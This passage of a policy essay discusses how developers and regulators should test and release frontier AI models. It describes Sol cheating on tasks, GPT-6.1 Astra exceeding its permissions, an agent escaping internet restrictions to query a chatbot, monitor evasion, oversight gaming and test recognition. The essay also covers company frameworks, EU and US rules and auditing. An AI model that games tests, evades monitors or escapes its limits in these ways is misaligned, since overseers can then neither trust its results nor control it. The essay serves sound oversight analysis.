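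GPT-5.6 Sol also regressed, and OpenAI released it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the company replayed coding tasks from its own employees before launch and found serious misconduct in 0.251% of them (about one in 400), a higher rate than for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged the increase in its system card and called the absolute number low. Before the public launch in July, it limited access to a small group of vetted partners for about two weeks, tested the system against attacks and strengthened its defences, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*.

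OpenAI released a model with worse conduct in July and withheld one in September. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the worse of the two. OpenAI may also have raised its standard for release, since it says it strengthened its alignment requirements after the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had published a threshold, readers could tell why it treated the two models differently.

Sol's tests also had a result that was neither a pass nor a failure. METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, found that Sol cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated. Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. A review plan needs a rule for such results. The rule could be to give no credit and base the estimate of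 ability on the higher figure.

### What each response does to the risk estimate

When a model fails its tests, the risk estimate returns to inherent risk, and the model still exists. In the earlier example, inherent risk was 2%, with 1.5 percentage points from misuse through the interface and 0.5 from stolen weights. Suppose the model fails the tests for both routes. The table assumes that outer safeguards have a credit of 0.8 against interface misuse, based on their own tests, and that vetted users account for a tenth of the interface risk.

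| Response | Estimate | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain and retest | 2% until the new version passes, if the old one is released meanwhile | Doubt about what the retraining changed |
| Add outer safeguards | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8% | The full risk from theft |
| Restrict users | 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65% | Vetted users, and anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Keep the model internal | 0.5%, plus the risk from employees' use | Theft, insiders, and the model's own actions |
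| Abandon it but keep the weights | 0.5%, or less in secure storage | Theft |
| Delete every copy | 0 for this model | The recipe, and perhaps the base model |

Developers can combine these. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added safeguards and planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group that it approves separately.

The example leaves out harm that a model does on its own initiative, which was the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. For that kind of harm, keeping a model internal may help very little, because employees give their agents code, credentials and long unattended tasks. Many of the security incidents OpenAI has disclosed involved internal models it never meant to release. A model that fails a test of conduct should not only stay off the market but also go back to the containment it had before the test, without access to real systems.

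Outer safeguards need new tests too. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might deserve less credit when used on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitors in some tests. A developer that responds to a failure by adding monitoring should show that the monitoring works on the model that failed.

OpenAI has also paused training, after an agent got past its internet restrictions on September 20 and queried a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but it ran for about two and a half hours. Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause prevented further incidents while it lasted, but any lasting reduction in risk has to come from removing that access.

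Deletion is the only response that brings the estimate to zero, but it wastes the money spent on training and removes a model that researchers may need to find out what went wrong. The failed model can also serve as a positive control for the next version of the test, because it has a known fault that nobody planted. Deletion achieves little if the developer keeps the base model and can repeat the later training. If a model is dangerous mainly because of what it might do by itself, keeping an encrypted copy with no network connection may be better. The case for deletion is stronger if the main danger is what a thief could do with the model's knowledge.

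### Repairing the fault, or learning the test

Most developers will want to retrain a model that fails. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

If a developer turns the test that its model failed into training exercises, the model may learn to ask permission whenever a task would take it outside its scope, or only when a task looks like one of the exercises. Both habits get full marks, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned. Barez makes the same point about GPT-6.1 Astra and asks for evidence that any improvement holds beyond the tests that exposed the problem.

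Some evidence suggests that targeted training can work. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research on covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. The researchers trained two models to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Across varied tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models might have become better at recognising tests, which could explain some of the improvement.

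It is hard to check whether reinforcement learning has taught a model to please its grader, because the grader normally rewards roughly what the user wants, so a model that aims to satisfy either will behave the same way. To tell these aims apart, a developer could save copies of the model at several stages of training, teach each copy that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, and see which one it does.

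This is direct evidence that more reinforcement learning can lead a model to give more weight to the grader's wishes and less to the user's. But the evidence comes from one run of an older model, and safety training might weaken the effect. It doesn't show that any retrained commercial model has learned to satisfy its tests.

The natural remedy, training the model in hundreds of different settings, may remove narrow tricks but strengthen the broadest one. A trick that works in only one setting should gain the model little, but varied training rewards any strategy that works across many. Respecting a user's limits could be one such strategy, but so could working out what earns reward and doing that. Developers could test this by running the same experiment on models that had more and less varied training.

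In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which is not always what the user intended, and says it often goes beyond its task. This is one critic's judgement and doesn't measure how often either behaviour occurs, so it only hints at how a model trained too closely to its graders might behave in use.

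### What a second pass should require

A model retrained after a failure should be given tests that its developer did not use to guide the retraining. Suppose a reviewer thinks the retraining is equally likely to have repaired the fault or to have only taught the model to pass the old test. If the model would pass the old test 95% of the time in either case, another pass leaves the probability of a real repair at 50%. Now suppose that a repaired model passes a fresh test 95% of the time, but one that learned only the old test passes 30% of the time. Passing a fresh test raises the probability of a real repair to 76%, and passing a second, independent one raises it to 91%. If the model has learned to recognise tests in general, fresh tests will help much less.

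A held-out test also stops being held out once a developer sees which cases its model failed and retrains in response. Those cases have then influenced the training, even if nobody trained on them directly. The reviewer therefore needs a reserve of tests and a record of who has seen each one. In its September corrections to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI began to identify which alignment tests it had built after training. A reviewer would need the same information about tests built after a failure.

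The same corrections define "oversight gaming" as a model reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored and acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. If a retrained model scores better but games oversight more, the reviewer should discount the improvement. OpenAI can count only cases where the model writes this reasoning down, so a low count is weaker evidence than a high one.

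The plan should also limit the number of retests, because each one gives an unsound model another chance to pass. All versions trained from the same base model should share one limit. Otherwise a developer could slightly retrain a failed version, give it a new number and start again with a full set of attempts. A model that has used up its attempts might still be safe, but the developer would have to go back to an earlier stage of training or release the model under safeguards strong enough to make up for the missing credit.

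Finally, the developer should have to explain the failure. OpenAI blamed Sol's misconduct on overeagerness to finish tasks and on reading instructions too permissively. That describes the behaviour well but doesn't identify what in the training produced it. Two months after Sol's public launch, GPT-6.1 Astra had similar trouble with permission. A useful explanation yields a prediction that someone can check. If rewards for persistence caused the fault, a copy trained without them should ask permission more often, and restoring them should bring the fault back. The tularemia researchers ran this kind of test with a deleted gene. Doing the same with a large model would be expensive, and results from a smaller one might not carry over, so a reviewer may have to accept a partial explanation and demand more fresh tests.

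### How much a failure should cost

A developer that expects to lose a great deal by failing has a reason to choose easy tests. It can do this without faking anything, by running 500 prompts where 3,000 are needed, putting less effort into drawing out hidden abilities, or writing a threshold that leaves room for judgement. But if failure has almost no consequences, the developer can keep submitting unfinished models until one passes, which makes the condition much less meaningful.

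GPT-6.1 Astra's failure fell somewhere between the two. OpenAI missed its October launch and a chance to show the model at its conference, while it was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. Within two months, though, it had a replacement on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the new model 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had probably also gained some goodwill by announcing the failure. A large company can tolerate a setback of this size, which may be one reason the public heard about the failure at all.

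The penalty for failing a test should be a moderate, predictable delay, long enough to find the cause and run new tests. The penalty for hiding a failure should be much heavier, such as the loss of all credit for every model built on the same base model. A developer would then risk less by running a hard test than by hiding its result. Fixing the tests and thresholds before training would also help, because the developer wouldn't yet know which tests its model would pass easily.

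David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, argues that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to include their culture as well as specific rules and laws. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that a company determined to game a set of rules will find a way. Such gaming is a serious problem for any rule that depends on the developer's own account of its failures. A company that would conceal a failed test could also present a retrained model as a new one, or give a convenient explanation for the failure. Records that the developer can't edit, such as a log of every test run kept by someone outside the company, would make this harder.

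## Who runs the tests and who decides

OpenAI chose the tests for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran them, set the passing threshold and decided that the model had not met it. A review can give these four jobs to different people. Under the pathogen rules, for example, the applicant runs the tests, but a federal committee decides what the results mean.

### Dividing the work

A developer can influence the outcome through any of the four jobs, so if it hands over one, it can still use the other three. Even after the results are in, it can explain away a failure.

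| | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Knows the model best | None | Fastest | Nobody new sees secrets |
| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | High in its speciality | Weak if it needs repeat business | Depends on when access starts | Relies on a contract |
| Government institute | By agreement in the US and UK | Varies by country | No commercial ties, but exposed to politics | Usually slower | Can handle classified material |
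| Licensed auditor | Could be a legal right | Would take years to build up | Stronger if it can lose its licence | Usually slower | Relies on professional rules |

The licensed auditor is still a proposal, while the other three already test models.

Developers may be the best people to run the most demanding tests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran against its biological weapons filters from April to September. Anthropic concluded that the system had met its goal of matching or exceeding the bounty hunters' combined findings. The company judged the comparison itself, and the target was its filters, not its safety training. Still, a company with full access and plenty of computing power could plausibly find more than outsiders can.

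Outside testing also creates risks. A third party ran the misconfigured test environment behind the Claude incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. An outside tester therefore needs the same containment as the developer.

Independent testing is harder to arrange when the developer picks the evaluator. The developer could privately hire three evaluators and publish only a favourable report. If the three work independently of one another, that report is no stronger evidence than a pass within three tries, which in the earlier example gave a probability of 0.70, instead of 0.83, that the model was sound. The reviewer should name the evaluator before testing starts or require every evaluator's report.

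The developer could reasonably prepare the model versions and run the expensive tests, while outsiders choose some held-out tests and repeat a sample of the rest. Someone who loses nothing from a delay should set the threshold and interpret the result.

### How much access and time outsiders get

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who grant more access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

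Testers can have very little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers of o3 less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. Testers can also lose access without warning. After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks while it added safeguards. The pause was a sensible precaution, but outsiders couldn't gather evidence until the company let them back in.

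Some recent access has been much deeper. For example, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its cybersecurity filters off. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting and, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, most recently questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. A reviewer can learn more from such a verdict than from a simple pass, because it separates the quality of the argument from the conclusion.

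Anthropic has also tried an AI reviewer. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal Slack channels, confidential documents and the company's source code, and asked it to check the part of the August Risk Report about misaligned models. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model found the section broadly honest but called one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. Using an AI reviewer avoids the usual problems of speed and secrecy, but this one wasn't independent because it was one of the models under assessment.

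### Company frameworks

Many large developers publish a policy on how they test for and respond to severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests.

Of the three leading companies' policies, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the closest to conditional credit. Google first assesses inherent risk by checking whether a model has reached a capability level that could lead to serious harm without safeguards. If it has, staff develop safeguards, which can include safety training, test them with methods such as red-teaming, and then estimate the residual risk. At the higher capability levels, they must also write a safety case. An internal governance body must accept the result before the model goes to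 outside users. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026).

Google sets no figure for acceptable residual risk and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a similar one with weaker safeguards is already public. Even if that conclusion is correct, it isn't evidence that Google's safety training works, so a reviewer shouldn't count it toward the credit for that training. For misuse risks, Google requires acceptable safeguards only before outside release, so a model without them can still be used internally and developed further.

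Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its safeguards, discusses how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. The report can also describe safeguards that Anthropic plans to introduce shortly, and no rule withholds credit for them until they are tested. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make its own contribution to risk small.

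According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy commits Anthropic to delay only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Otherwise, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing.

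Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. That argument bears on whether to release a model, not on how dangerous the model is, so a reviewer could accept it and still give the safety training no credit.

The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model above that research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

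In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure that an outside check might have caught. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), its filters against bioweapons questions had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, affecting 133 million exchanges. Clubic explains that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of alerts. Anthropic rechecked the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". The lower rating dated from February, when the filters were still off. An auditor might also have missed the gap, but could at least have asked for proof that the filters were running.

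OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to capability levels that the company defines. As METR quotes it, OpenAI does not deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, which the chief executive or a delegate then makes. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document for new laws in California and Europe.

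The main weakness is the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
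|---|---|---|---|
| Can untested safeguards earn credit? | Not for outside release, since assessment includes testing | Possibly; no rule prevents it | Unclear; no stated standard of proof |
| Who judges them? | An internal governance body | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| What does failure require? | No outside release until the risk is acceptable | Delay in two competitive situations | No release at "High"; safeguards during development at "Critical" |
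| Must outsiders take part? | Where "required or appropriate" | For some reports | At OpenAI's discretion |

At all three companies, insiders set the threshold and decide what a result means. None of the frameworks commits the company in advance to a numerical pass threshold for safety training.

### The European Union

The European Union has detailed rules on outside testing. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign.

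The code covers all three kinds of test in this review design. Signatories promise safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and capability tests that reduce the chance of a model sandbagging. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its remaining risk acceptable, but they also define what is acceptable. In the passage METR quotes, they are asked to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

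Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders test the model alongside their own staff. Testers should get adequate time (the code suggests 20 business days as a guide) and adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

A company can skip the outside tests if the new model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks it already considers acceptable. This is close to giving credit in advance, and GPT-6.1 Astra's regression is a reason not to assume that a successor will be as safe. A company can also go ahead without outside tests if it has searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment, but nobody else has to agree that the allowance is adequate.

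Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CNA reported that by the end of August, EU regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI.

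These powers let the Commission overrule a developer's interpretation of a test, which no company framework allows an outsider to do. But the Commission does not approve models before release. The developer decides first, and the Commission has to find a problem before it can change the outcome.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it judges its safeguards and how it uses third parties. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

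SB 53 doesn't require an outside evaluation, so a company can state that no outsider took part and still comply. The law mainly makes voluntary promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties give companies some reason to keep their promises, but they also encourage companies to make those promises vague.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows much of California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state approves models before release.

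Federal law could replace parts of both. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a lot of state law. He quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says the bill would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AISI has produced much of the best independent evidence on current models, including the jailbreak times, the sandbagging contest and the simulated attacks by Astra. It tests models by agreement with their developers and can publish what it finds. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, which remains the developer's decision.

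President Biden's administration set up the American institute to write standards and test models before release. It now has a new name and a much smaller role than its British counterpart. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls the American institute a "bit player".

The federal government has a newer voluntary testing scheme. An order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finalised the scheme in August 2026 without disclosing its text, test metrics or start date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In September, CBS News found that the scheme was still unpublished.

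Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train on them. That reason doesn't apply to the threshold or the rule for interpreting results. If those are secret too, nobody outside can tell whether the government treated two companies alike.

A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October. It has told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Incident reports could help a reviewer decide when credit should lapse, but they arrive too late to support granting it.

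### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump that endorsed outside evaluation. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

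Anthropic had gone further in its July policy, recommending that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate. That would move the final decision outside the company. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether the controls work and reports to the board, but cannot block a release.

The accord is not legally binding, names no auditors and sets no technical standard for what they must test. A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies criticises the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, so nobody could prove that they had broken this commitment. They use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and work on standards.

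On December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. For safety training, the companies would also have to say whether an auditor tests the model itself or only checks that the company has a testing process.

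### A proposal for professional auditors

Brundage and colleagues set out in January 2026 how such audits could work. They propose four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the whole organisation. They want the leading companies to reach it soon.
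- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Auditors could inspect a model's internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They would also define their own measures and criteria, which would take the choice of tests away from the developer. Their conclusions would lapse automatically once the underlying assumptions no longer held, much as conditional credit would under its lapse rules.

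To keep auditors independent, the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The people who made the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work from it. They also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Higher assurance levels would help only if auditors examined how good the tests were. An auditor who only confirmed that a company ran its planned tests would not learn whether the tests were large enough.

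### The case for leaving it to the companies

Supporters of the accord think companies should manage these risks with little direct regulation. Trump said the firms would be "policing each other". The vice president also praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

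Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that detailed rules made in advance can be too prescriptive and harm innovation, while companies and specialist auditors can adapt as the technology changes. It adds that letting companies choose auditors who don't need a government licence avoids the usual problems of licensing. In its view, the accord may also have some force, because the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise, and courts could use audit records to distinguish negligence from an honest accident.

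The point about flexibility is good, since a law that listed approved jailbreak tests in 2025 would already have been useless against the attacks of 2026. The point about enforcement is weaker, because a regulator can punish a broken promise only if the promise was specific enough to show that it was broken.

Sanger replies that drug companies can't approve their own drugs, and Boeing can't certify its own planes. In practice, the American regulator lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, but the regulator sets the standard and issues the certificate. AI companies could keep a similar role in designing and running tests, where their knowledge is most valuable. They have much less claim to setting the standard or deciding whether a model meets it. Deciding how much risk the public should bear takes no special knowledge of a company's model, and a company racing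 its rivals has a strong interest in the answer.
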